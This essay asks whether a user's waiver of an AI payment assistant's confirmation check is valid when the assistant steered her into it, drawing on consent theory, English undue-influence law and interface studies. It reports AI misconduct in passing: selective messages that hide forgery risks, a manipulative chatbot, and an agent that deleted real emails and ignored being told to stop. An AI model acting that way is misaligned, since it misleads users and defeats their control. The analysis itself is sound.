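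Hyams reaches a similar conclusion from the principle that nobody should gain by violating another person's rights. In his example, a thief takes a fishing boat that has been idle for months and catches fish with it. The owner has lost no fish, but the thief still should not keep the catch. Hyams also counts freedom from a duty as a gain, so a provider that got Mara's waiver by violating her rights should not gain the freedom to pay without asking.

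The principle can apply even if the provider violated someone else's rights rather than the user's. Hyams imagines that Alan threatens to punch Betty if she offers more than £2 for Charlie's hammock, and then buys it from Charlie for £3. Alan has not threatened Charlie, but he should not profit from threatening Betty. A provider would be in Alan's position if it illegally suppressed a consumer group's report on its error rate and then asked Mara for a waiver.

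Hyams adds that a victim should not lose out because of a violation, whoever committed it. He would therefore probably reject the waiver that the false bank caller obtained, even though the provider was innocent. So he and Owens disagree about cases where the provider is innocent, but both reject a waiver that the provider obtained by violating Mara's rights.

Someone might accept all this and still prefer a different remedy, in which the waiver releases the provider but the provider must compensate Mara for any loss. Hyams replies that this doesn't match how people think about consent, since nobody believes that the gunman owns the bicycle until he gives it back. The two remedies also differ in practice, even when a refund would replace the money Mara lost. She would have to notice a forged invoice before she could claim the refund, and until then she might not have enough in her account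 to pay her rent.

The provider's records strengthen the case against release. Dougherty considers a principle that is more lenient to recipients, on which pressure invalidates consent only if the recipient has specific evidence of it. He adapts an argument by Renée Bolinger, who observes that a patient's consent frees a surgeon from responsibility for the risks the surgeon disclosed. Consent can do this only if the surgeon can tell that the patient has given it. Dougherty rejects the principle, but Mara's waiver might be invalid even under it. A friend who talked her into something would probably have forgotten most of the conversation, whereas the provider may have specific evidence: the message it sent her, her question about forged invoices, her 19 earlier refusals, and a test in which fewer people accepted the complete message.

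A transcript shows what the assistant wrote but not whether it changed Mara's mind. The phone experiment by Sommers and Bohns also suggests that readers underestimate how hard it is to refuse a request. The transcript also does not reveal that training made one message more common than another. An assistant without access to earlier conversations may see only that the check is off, though the company that runs it can usually find out more.

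### Arguments for release

The money is Mara's, and if the assistant keeps asking after she has switched off the check, it seems to override her decision for her own good. Hyams thinks paternalism can justify ignoring consent mainly when the person is incompetent or when the act consented to is almost never in anyone's interest, as with torture. Neither condition holds here, because Mara is a competent adult and many sensible people use automatic payments.

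In reply, someone can oppose release without doubting Mara's judgement. Hyams points out that a person with a false belief is likely to choose badly wherever the belief came from, so paternalism cannot explain why it matters whether someone else deceived her. People who care about the source of her mistake are objecting to the provider's conduct. Refusing release is then a remedy for that conduct rather than a way to protect Mara from her own choices, just as a court returns a stolen bicycle to remedy the theft.

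This reply works only while Mara is mistaken. If she learns about forged invoices and still wants the check turned off, a provider that kept asking because her first waiver was defective would be overriding her. Her original "yes" may not have released the provider from any duty, but she has now made an informed decision.

Defenders of release can also point out that other people influence every choice. Hyams faces a version of this problem. A man comes home shaken after being attacked in the street. His partner comforts him and they have sex, which neither would have wanted that evening without the attack. It would be absurd to conclude that neither of them consented. Hyams suggests that a voluntary decision usually breaks the link between a violation and what follows. On this view, the violation invalidates consent only if it makes the consent involuntary, by leaving the person no reasonable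 alternative, affecting her beliefs or impairing her ability to reason.

On this answer, a waiver remains effective despite most ordinary influence, including a good mood, a friend's example or an accurate report of six correct bills. Hyams's account would probably also treat Mara's waiver as effective if she gave in on the twentieth evening knowing all the facts, because she could reasonably have refused again. The argument for release, that all choices are influenced, is therefore fairly strong when the provider has nagged or flattered her, but weak when it has hidden a major risk.

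Third, people need to be able to rely on a clear answer about whether a waiver is in effect. If an assistant could disregard an instruction whenever it detected signs that it had influenced the user's choice, Mara would not know what her settings did. The power would also be easy to abuse, since a provider that charged for confirmations could find a defect in every attempt to switch them off.

But a provider that made Mara's answer unreliable has little right to complain that it relied on that answer. A shopkeeper who covers part of a price tag cannot hold a customer to the part she could read. The need for certainty is a better reason to presume that a waiver is valid until someone raises a specific doubt. Even a waiver that fails may have some moral effect. Dougherty allows that consent can make an act less seriously wrong without making it permissible, much as Pettigrew thinks consent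 can be partly effective. Paying Mara's bill after a steered "yes" would then be wrong, but less wrong than paying it after she had refused.

### Undue influence in English law

English courts have long had to decide when to hold people to agreements that someone they trusted persuaded them to make. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided eight appeals. In seven of them, a wife had offered a bank her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or those of his business. When the bank tried to take the home, she argued that her husband had used undue influence, meaning he had misused his influence over her. Four of the seven appeals succeeded.

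A person who claims undue influence normally has to prove it. Lord Nicholls explained that she can usually do so by showing that she trusted the other party to manage her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for explanation. The other party then has to produce evidence to show that he did not abuse her trust.

The second condition prevents the law from treating every favour as suspect. Without it, Lord Nicholls wrote, courts would have to presume that a child's Christmas present to a parent resulted from undue influence. A transaction that is worse for the vulnerable person needs a better explanation. A wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily call for explanation, because the family may depend on the business.

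Mara would probably meet the first condition, because she lets the assistant handle her bills. Whether she met the second would depend on what she gave up. Letting the assistant pay bills of up to 150 euros without asking needs less explanation than letting it pay any company any amount, though a user who had just confirmed forty genuine bills would have an obvious reason even for the broader waiver. If a court did want an explanation, the provider could produce the conversation, which would help its case if the assistant had sent the complete message and harm it if the assistant had sent the selective one.

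Independent advice can help rebut the presumption, but the House of Lords treated it as evidence rather than proof. Advice normally ensures that a person understands the transaction, but she can fully understand a large gift and still make it under someone else's influence. The wives' lawyers argued that the advice was often so perfunctory that the whole system was a charade. The court still let banks rely on a solicitor's confirmation that he had advised the wife, unless the bank knew or should have realised that he had not advised her properly.

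The doctrine is still in use. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) lists *Etridge* among the most prominent cases, and the UK Supreme Court returned to the subject in June 2025.

The comparison with Mara's assistant fails in several ways. English law automatically treats solicitors and doctors as having influence over their clients and patients, but it does not normally treat banks this way, and her provider may be more like a bank. The doctrine also implies that someone behaved improperly, so it fits a message deliberately written to hide a risk better than one that a test selected by accident. The presumption is particularly useful where there is little direct evidence, since no bank can investigate what a husband tells his wife at home, but an assistant's conversations usually leave a record. The presumption could still help Mara, because the provider holds the evidence and she may not be able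 to get it.

Timing also matters, because a court decides whether to set aside one large transaction after it has happened, whereas Mara's assistant has to decide what to do each time a bill arrives. The bills are usually too small to justify paying a solicitor.

### When clients waive claims against their lawyers

American lawyers face a stricter rule. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct for states to adopt. Its Model Rule 1.8(h) bars a lawyer from agreeing with a client in advance to limit malpractice liability unless an independent lawyer represents the client in making the agreement. The rule was a complete ban until the ABA added this exception in 1983, according to The Law for Lawyers Today's *Rule 1.8(h)* (2023).

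The State Bar of Michigan explains that the client must actually have independent representation to meet this condition, and that consulting another lawyer is not enough. It also applies the rule to agreements that shorten the time a client has to sue, because they limit the lawyer's liability indirectly. A provider could similarly weaken Mara's check by leaving it on but treating ten seconds of silence as approval.

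The rule is less strict once the mistake has happened. A lawyer may settle a malpractice claim with a client who has no other lawyer if the lawyer advises the client in writing to seek independent legal advice and gives the client a reasonable chance to get it. The Rhode Island Ethics Advisory Panel (2025) approved a settlement in which a firm would pay a client and finish a lawsuit free of charge. The client had proposed these terms after consulting an outside lawyer.

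This difference matters for Mara because her waiver covers bills that nobody has seen yet. She can check the amount and the company's name before approving a particular 400-euro bill, but if she switches off the check, she gives up protection against mistakes whose size she cannot know. The lawyers' rule suggests that a standing waiver should meet a higher standard than approval of a single payment.

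But a client who agrees to limit a lawyer's liability gives up compensation while the lawyer must still do competent work, whereas Mara releases the assistant from its duty to ask. She also usually has less at stake, and it would be absurd to make her hire a lawyer before changing a payment setting. The rule also concerns the lawyer's professional conduct, so it does not by itself settle whether a client's waiver is valid.

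### Five versions of Mara's waiver

Changing only one thing at a time makes the arguments and the legal comparisons easier to assess. In the first four versions below, Mara switches off the check after reading the selective message. The steering is decisive if she would have kept the check after reading a message that mentioned forged invoices. In the fifth version, the steering comes from the operator, a company that builds a payment service on another company's AI model.

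| Version | What happened | Is the duty to ask released? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and decisive | The product team cut the warning to get more acceptances, and Mara would have kept the check if she had read it | No |
| Intended but not decisive | The team cut the warning, but Mara had already decided to drop the check before a long trip | Yes, though the provider acted wrongly |
| Unintended and decisive | A test selected the message, nobody noticed the omission, and Mara would have kept the check if she had known | Probably not |
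| Unintended and not decisive | A test selected the message, but Mara had already decided | Yes |
| Operator's screen | The operator's screen hid the option to keep the check, and Mara thought she had to continue; the assistant only received the setting "confirmations off" | No, but the assistant's developer may have an excuse |

The first version is the easiest, because Dougherty's standard and Bromwich and Millum's account both rule out release. Hyams would agree if withholding the warning violated Mara's rights, but he notes that people disagree about what information others owe them. Some think a seller owes a buyer no information, and that even a false claim invalidates consent only if the seller explicitly guaranteed it. Others think people have a right not to be misled, which a literally true statement can violate. A third group thinks people also have a right to relevant information.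 Mara has a strong claim on either of the last two views if she asked about risks and the assistant mentioned only the six correct bills. The first view favours the provider, but it suits strangers haggling over a used car better than a company that has agreed to protect her money.

In the second version, the provider tried to mislead Mara but did not change her decision. Dougherty describes a similar case in which you invite your father to stay because you want to see him, and he then threatens to destroy your childhood possessions if you cancel. The threat upsets you but doesn't affect your decision, so he is not trespassing when he arrives. Mara's waiver is valid for the same reason, though she can still complain about the message. It would be reasonable to expect the provider to show that she had already decided, perhaps with a request she made the day before.

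The test should be what Mara would have done without any of the provider's improper influences, because testing each influence separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose the selective message and a hidden "keep" button would each have been enough to make her give up the check. Removing only one would not have changed her choice, so neither would count as decisive, even though the provider's design caused her to give up the check.

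The third version is harder to decide. Philosophers disagree about whether unintended steering can be manipulation, but whether the waiver releases the assistant need not depend on the answer. Hyams holds that a rights violation can invalidate consent even if the violator did not intend or foresee that effect. He compares this to a case in which Jack pushes Jill down a hill and she falls into a hidden mineshaft. Jack owes her compensation for her injuries even though he did not know the shaft was there. But Jack meant to push her, whereas the product team may not have known that it was withholding anything. If nobody at the company knew about the forged invoices, the waiver fails Dougherty's standard but may pass Bromwich and Millum's, which is why the table has only "probably not".

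If the steering was unintended and did not change the user's decision, the waiver releases the assistant. The provider should still correct the message, because it may change the next user's decision.

In the fifth version, the operator cannot rely on the waiver just because the assistant said nothing misleading. The operator owed Mara the check, designed the screen and uses the assistant to pay, so it is still fully responsible even though the tasks are split between two pieces of software.

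The developer of the underlying model is more like the bank in *Etridge*, which received a wife's consent after her husband had influenced her. The House of Lords explained that a bank traditionally lost the benefit of such an agreement only if it knew about the misconduct. Since a 1993 case, a bank can also lose it if it should have known. Whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to make sure she understands the risk, though it doesn't have to investigate the marriage. By analogy, a developer that sees only "confirmations off" might be entitled to assume that the screen was fair, but not if Mara wrote to the assistant, "Why did nobody ask me about this bill?"

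Dougherty's account separates the developer's blame from Mara's rights. If her waiver is invalid, the duty to ask remains even when the developer has no reason to suspect a problem. The developer's ignorance is a reason for her not to be angry with the developer, but it does not show that she gave permission.

### A rule for doubtful waivers

Providers usually cannot tell which version applies to a particular user. One way to decide under this uncertainty is to weigh the probable benefit of respecting the waiver against the probable harm of acting on an invalid one. The following rule is only an illustration:

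Act on the waiver if p × b > (1 − p) × h

Here, *p* is the chance that the waiver is valid, *b* is the benefit to the user of dropping the protection, and *h* is the harm of dropping it wrongly. The rule is equivalent to *p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*), so the assistant must be more confident that the waiver is valid when the possible harm is greater.

| Harm compared with benefit | The chance of validity must exceed |
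|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 67% |
| Five times as large | 83% |
| 20 times as large | 95% |
| 100 times as large | 99% |

In the hidden-button example, 69 per cent of acceptances would have happened anyway. Suppose that is also the chance that the waiver is valid. The rule then permits the assistant to act on the waiver only if the harm is less than about 2.2 times the benefit (0.69 ÷ 0.31). The assistant may therefore act if the harm equals the benefit, but not if the harm is 20 times the benefit.

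Under this rule, the assistant may pay some bills without asking but should ask about others. Suppose that confirming a bill takes Mara half a minute, which she values at 15 cents. A 110-euro bill from her usual electricity company has a one in 10,000 chance of being forged, so the average loss from paying without asking is about one cent, and the assistant may pay. A 9,000-euro invoice from an unknown company has a one in 50 chance of being forged, so the average loss is 180 euros. Even if the waiver is 99 per cent likely to be valid, the weighted harm is 1.80 euros and the weighted benefit is less than 15 cents, so the assistant should ask. If Mara did want all bills paid automatically, the unnecessary question takes half a minute of her time.

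However, the share of people whom a design did not sway is a poor estimate of the share whose consent is valid. Evidence about Mara should change the figure. A provider that profits from fewer confirmations should not choose the figures alone, and *b* should include only Mara's benefit, not the provider's savings.

The rule also faces a moral objection. If 100 users have waivers that are each 69 per cent likely to be valid, and the harm equals the benefit, the rule allows the assistant to act on all of them, and on average 31 people lose a protection they did not validly give up. A surgeon could not justify operating on 100 patients by saying that 69 of them had probably consented. The rule would usually forbid the surgery because the harm is so great, but that is the wrong reason if what matters is each patient's right to decide. The rule is therefore better as a way to limit damage when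 the facts remain uncertain than as a test of whether someone has given permission.

### What developers let users switch off

Developers have published rules for their models that cover some of these choices. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new edition on 29 October 2026, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

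OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each rule has a level of authority that determines who can change it. Users cannot remove the hard safety boundaries. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that users can explicitly override user-level principles, and that the assistant can set aside weaker guidelines without an explicit instruction. The October edition of the Model Spec moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the highest level to the user level. A user can therefore tell an agent to stop limiting or reporting the side effects of its work, which is a waiver much like Mara's. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports one assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

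When OpenAI announced an earlier edition of its rules, it wrote that its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and should help people make their own best decisions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the rule against steering covered selective emphasis and omission. That would rule out Mara's selective message if the assistant used it to pursue an agenda.

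The October edition discusses what a model should do when a user might later regret a request. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against models that optimise for immediate approval. It wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information and, when appropriate, to help her reflect. But the model should not treat its prediction of what she might decide as a decision she has already made.

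Under this principle, Mara's assistant could not disable the check based on a prediction that she would agree, or keep it running based only on a prediction that she would change her mind. It could tell her about the forged invoices and let her decide. However, the passage does not mention waivers that the model itself encouraged, or settle whether her original waiver counts in the meantime. If a user-level override only has to be explicit, Mara's click would qualify however the assistant obtained it.

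Published rules also describe intended behaviour, which may differ from what a model does. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's constitution describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. In the version Anthropic published in January 2026, users can change some of Claude's defaults. For example, a user who wants to talk about personal struggles can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of risk. The user can therefore waive this protection, but not when they would most need it.

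Under the same version, Claude should not manipulate people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Claude must also not intentionally create false impressions through selective framing, even if every statement is true. An assistant that knew about forged invoices and hid them from Mara would break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers an omission that training unintentionally made more common. These principles govern how Claude may influence Mara, but they don't settle whether it may act on a waiver it obtained by breaking them.

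## How a doubtful waiver can be made valid

If Mara's waiver is invalid because the message hid a risk, her provider cannot make it valid by guessing that she would have agreed anyway. Chwang rejects this reasoning in medicine, where a doctor needs the patient's actual agreement in light of the facts, except perhaps in emergencies. Dougherty would accept the waiver if the missing fact made no difference to her decision, but the provider would need evidence about Mara herself. So the provider usually has to disclose the risk and ask her again. Her new answer covers only later bills, not the 400 euros the provider has already paid.

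| Remedy | Defect it repairs | Defect it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Giving both descriptions | Mara read only the favourable one | The order may still sway her |
| Asking again in neutral words | She misread the request | Beliefs from earlier conversations |
| Equal buttons | Refusing was harder than agreeing | Missing information |
| A settings page outside the chat | The assistant argued while she decided | False beliefs she brings with her |
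| Independent advice | Only the provider told her about the risk | Pressure to agree |
| A narrow waiver | She gave up more than she realised | Whatever made her agree |
| An expiry date | The waiver outlasts her reasons for it | The same influence at renewal |
| Easy withdrawal | She cannot undo a mistake | She has to notice the mistake |

### Balanced descriptions and debiasing

A surgeon can avoid favouring either description by mentioning both 90 per cent survival and 10 per cent mortality, but Chwang and Director both point out that the patient may still give more weight to whichever figure comes first. She might agree to surgery after hearing "90 per cent survive, 10 per cent die" but refuse it if the order were reversed.

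The experiments suggest that giving both descriptions works much like giving only the positive one. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a review, describes an experiment on a treatment that was more effective but more toxic than the alternative. People who read only the negative description found the treatment less attractive than did people who read the positive description or both. The surgery experiment in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* had a similar result. The positive wording may dominate when people read both, or the negative wording may mislead them when it stands alone. Either way, framing may still influence people who read a balanced message.

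Chwang therefore prefers debiasing, which means removing the framing effect itself. It succeeds if the patient would give the same answer whichever equivalent description she heard. He suggests having patients list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment and explaining framing effects to them thoroughly. If a patient remains biased after a good-faith explanation, he thinks whether her consent is valid depends on what consent is for. The attempt to debias her may be enough if the purpose is to give her a fair chance to refuse, but not if it is to secure a fully rational decision.

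Director doubts that debiasing works, and he argues in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* that respect for consent would not require it even if it did. He thinks that if telling patients about framing doesn't change their choices, doctors have no more duty to mention framing than to mention the operating room number.

The evidence favours making people think about the decision rather than teaching them about bias. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* found in three studies that more deliberation was associated with a smaller framing effect. Training had uneven results in *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, which also tested qualified doctors in Argentina. Lessons on sampling reduced one framing effect among the students but only partly among the doctors. On another question, lessons on probability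 reversed the students' bias instead of removing it. Chwang considers the similar worry that a patient told to think like an insurance agent might become more cautious than one told to think like a scientist.

Writing down one reason for dropping the check and one against it would take Mara about a minute. That seems reasonable before she allows unlimited payments, but excessive for a limit of 150 euros.

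### Warnings during the conversation

These remedies apply to the request itself, but an assistant can also steer Mara in the conversation before it. AI Watchdog is a program that monitors a chat and warns the user when the chatbot seems to be manipulating her, using an animated dog that barks beside the chat.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on 150 Americans in five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation. At fixed points in each task, the chatbot used the same five steering tactics, including flattery, slanted descriptions and claims to have human memories. Participants chose whether to follow each suggestion and could flag any message they thought was manipulative.

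| Group | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning at the time, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the simple warning at the time produced a statistically significant fall in compliance. The researchers had predicted that the warning with a written reply would work best, but the reply had no detectable benefit, and the groups were too small to show whether it did harm.

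Across the experiment, 80 per cent of participants flagged no manipulative messages. Afterwards, the groups gave similar ratings of how much manipulation there had been. So the simple warning changed what people did without measurably changing what they noticed. Perhaps it made them reconsider and reject an overpriced hotel without concluding that the chatbot had misled them. It may also have made them wary of everything the chatbot wrote, because about three in ten warnings appeared at points where the script contained no tactic. Some people may have noticed a tactic and not bothered to flag it.

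For Mara's consent, resisting a tactic matters more than recognising it, because her decision has to rest on something better than the tactic, whether or not she can identify it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues accept that a warning which changes people's choices without their awareness is itself a kind of persuasion, and they want independent audits of the monitor as well as the chatbot. The problem is less serious when a warning leads someone to keep a protection, because the duty remains unless she validly waives it, and she can refuse for any reason.

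The size of the benefit is uncertain. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads puts the reduction between 8 and 28 percentage points. The other methods may have had effects too small for the experiment to detect. Participants didn't have to pay for the hotel or stay in it, so they had less reason to be careful than Mara, who is spending her own money.

A permanent warning label seems to help less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some of them saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Those people trusted the chatbot slightly less, but the label did not reliably make them less convinced that they had been right or more willing to repair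 the relationship.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that timing explains their different results. For example, people may find it easier to reconsider a hotel than their own behaviour. But the discouraging result comes from a much larger sample, so a provider should not assume that a standing notice about its assistant's bias would make Mara's waiver valid.

### Moving the choice and limiting it

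On a settings page, Mara can compare her options without an assistant answering each of her doubts. The risk of forged invoices has to appear on the page itself, because she may arrive with a false belief from the chat. The page should also be easy to reach, since extra steps deter people from accepting as well as from refusing.

The setting must also bind the assistant. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. A separate program should therefore enforce Mara's payment limit, so that the assistant cannot ignore or change it.

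An independent source could supply the facts that the provider has a reason to leave out. For example, an outside auditor could publish how often the assistant pays forged invoices. This would be much cheaper than hiring the independent lawyer that some legal rules require. However, knowing the error rate would not help Mara if she agreed because she was tired of being asked.

Narrow waivers limit the damage from any defect that remains. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), Li, Khabra and colleagues tested ConLeash, a program that lets users permanently allow an action within limits, such as searches in one folder. Before the test, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts. With ConLeash, they chose a limited "always allow" in 46 per cent of decisions, compared with 13 per cent for the unlimited version on an ordinary screen. The program then let 42 per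 cent of actions through without a new prompt.

Sixteen people is a very small sample, and choosing a narrow option does not prove that someone has read it. But the limits also worked in a replay of 50 real work sessions, where ConLeash caught 278 of 291 actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. A blanket "always allow" would have caught none of them.

ConLeash cannot yet handle time limits, such as permission for today only. An expiry date would help Mara because a persuasive conversation's effect can fade within months while the setting stays the same. Until the waiver expires, she needs an easy way to withdraw it and a regular list of the bills the assistant paid without asking, which would give her a reason to consider withdrawing it.

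### When the remedies cause fatigue

Nearly all these remedies give Mara more to read or answer. If every bill came with two descriptions, a warning, and a list of pros and cons, she would probably soon approve them all without reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents that handle users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without approval, and some did so to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

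More informative requests also take longer to answer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. They approved 55 per cent of the forbidden actions with a short, conventional prompt, and 24 per cent with a screen that repeated the instructions and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps. The screen also raised the typical decision time from 16 seconds to 33. Such a screen could show Mara that five payments of 90 euros add up to one suspicious bill of 450 euros, but she is unlikely to read it carefully forty times a month.

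One solution is to ask only when a mistake would be serious. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. Asking less often has a cost, though, because the assistant might not ask about the bill that matters. Suppose Mara would catch a forged invoice 5 per cent of the time if the assistant asked about every large bill, and 17 per cent of the time if it asked rarely. These are the refusal rates from late and early in the Claude Code sessions, though repetition may not explain the whole gap. If *s* is the chance that the assistant's selection includes the forged invoice, asking rarely is better when:

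0.17 × *s* > 0.05

So *s* must be above 29 per cent. An assistant that selected 90 per cent of forged invoices would triple Mara's chance of catching one, to about 15 per cent. That is still low, so the question should also explain why the bill looks unusual.

Another solution is to ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some agents already do this. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. Mara could approve a list of expected bills at the start of each month, and the assistant would ask her only about departures from it.

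Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested a similar compromise on 48 people supervising AI agents. They used a mathematical model to choose when people should check the work, balancing the time each interruption took against the time needed to redo mistakes. Compared with checking only at the end, this cut task time by 13.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. They did not compare this with checking every step. The model also assumes that people can redo failed work, but Mara may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

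Asking users fewer questions does not guarantee better decisions, either. Yan had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. Another first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of questions from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked only 40 per cent of the excessive actions, while the other group blocked 60 per cent.

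The people who set rules chose "ask" 81 per cent of the time, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to cut the number of questions without improving the ones that remain.

### A procedure for Mara's assistant

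Suppose the provider discovers that Mara switched off her check after reading the message that didn't mention forged invoices. The following procedure combines the remedies and adds few requests, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The provider looks for a specific reason to doubt the waiver, such as a missing warning or a long run of refusals. If it finds none, it leaves the setting alone.
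2. While the doubt remains, the assistant pays modest bills from familiar companies and asks about large or unusual ones.
3. The provider raises the waiver in the next monthly plan, when Mara is already reviewing her payments and no urgent bill is waiting.
4. The plan links to a settings page that the assistant did not write and cannot change. It states the time she would save, the audited error rate and the chance of recovering a mistaken payment.
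5. The page offers four options in the same style: ask above 100 euros, ask above 300 euros, ask only about new companies and unusual amounts, or never ask. If she closes it without choosing, the check comes back on.
6. The assistant answers her questions but doesn't recommend an option, and a separate monitor warns her if it starts to argue for one.
7. If she chooses "never ask", the page has her write one reason for and one against before she confirms.
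8. Her answer stands for six months, whether she keeps the check or drops it. A waiver then lapses unless she renews it in that month's plan.
9. Each plan lists the bills the assistant paid without asking, beside a button that restores the check immediately.

Mara would review 12 plans a year, and the provider would bring up the waiver at most twice. She could still change the setting herself at any time.

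### When her preference has already changed

Now suppose the assistant has spent a year sending Mara summaries that congratulate her on every minute she saves and describe people who check their bills as anxious. The summaries never mentioned three wrong bills her check had caught. She has come to see checking as a weakness. When the settings page appears, she reads the error rate, understands it and chooses "never ask".

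She would give the same answer on any day and in any wording, so her choice passes Chwang's test for framing. But the provider's influence may still explain her answer. Giving her accurate facts doesn't undo that influence, because the summaries changed how much she cares about a wrong payment as well as what she knew about the risk.

Mandava and Millum would probably accept her waiver, since she now knows the facts and could refuse. Pettigrew's contrast between preferences gives a reason to doubt it, because she formed hers with little chance to see what the check did for her. The provider could tell her about the three wrong bills and offer her a month with the check on, so she could judge it from experience. If she declines, imposing the month would override an informed adult, and asking her again every evening would apply the kind of pressure that makes other waivers doubtful.
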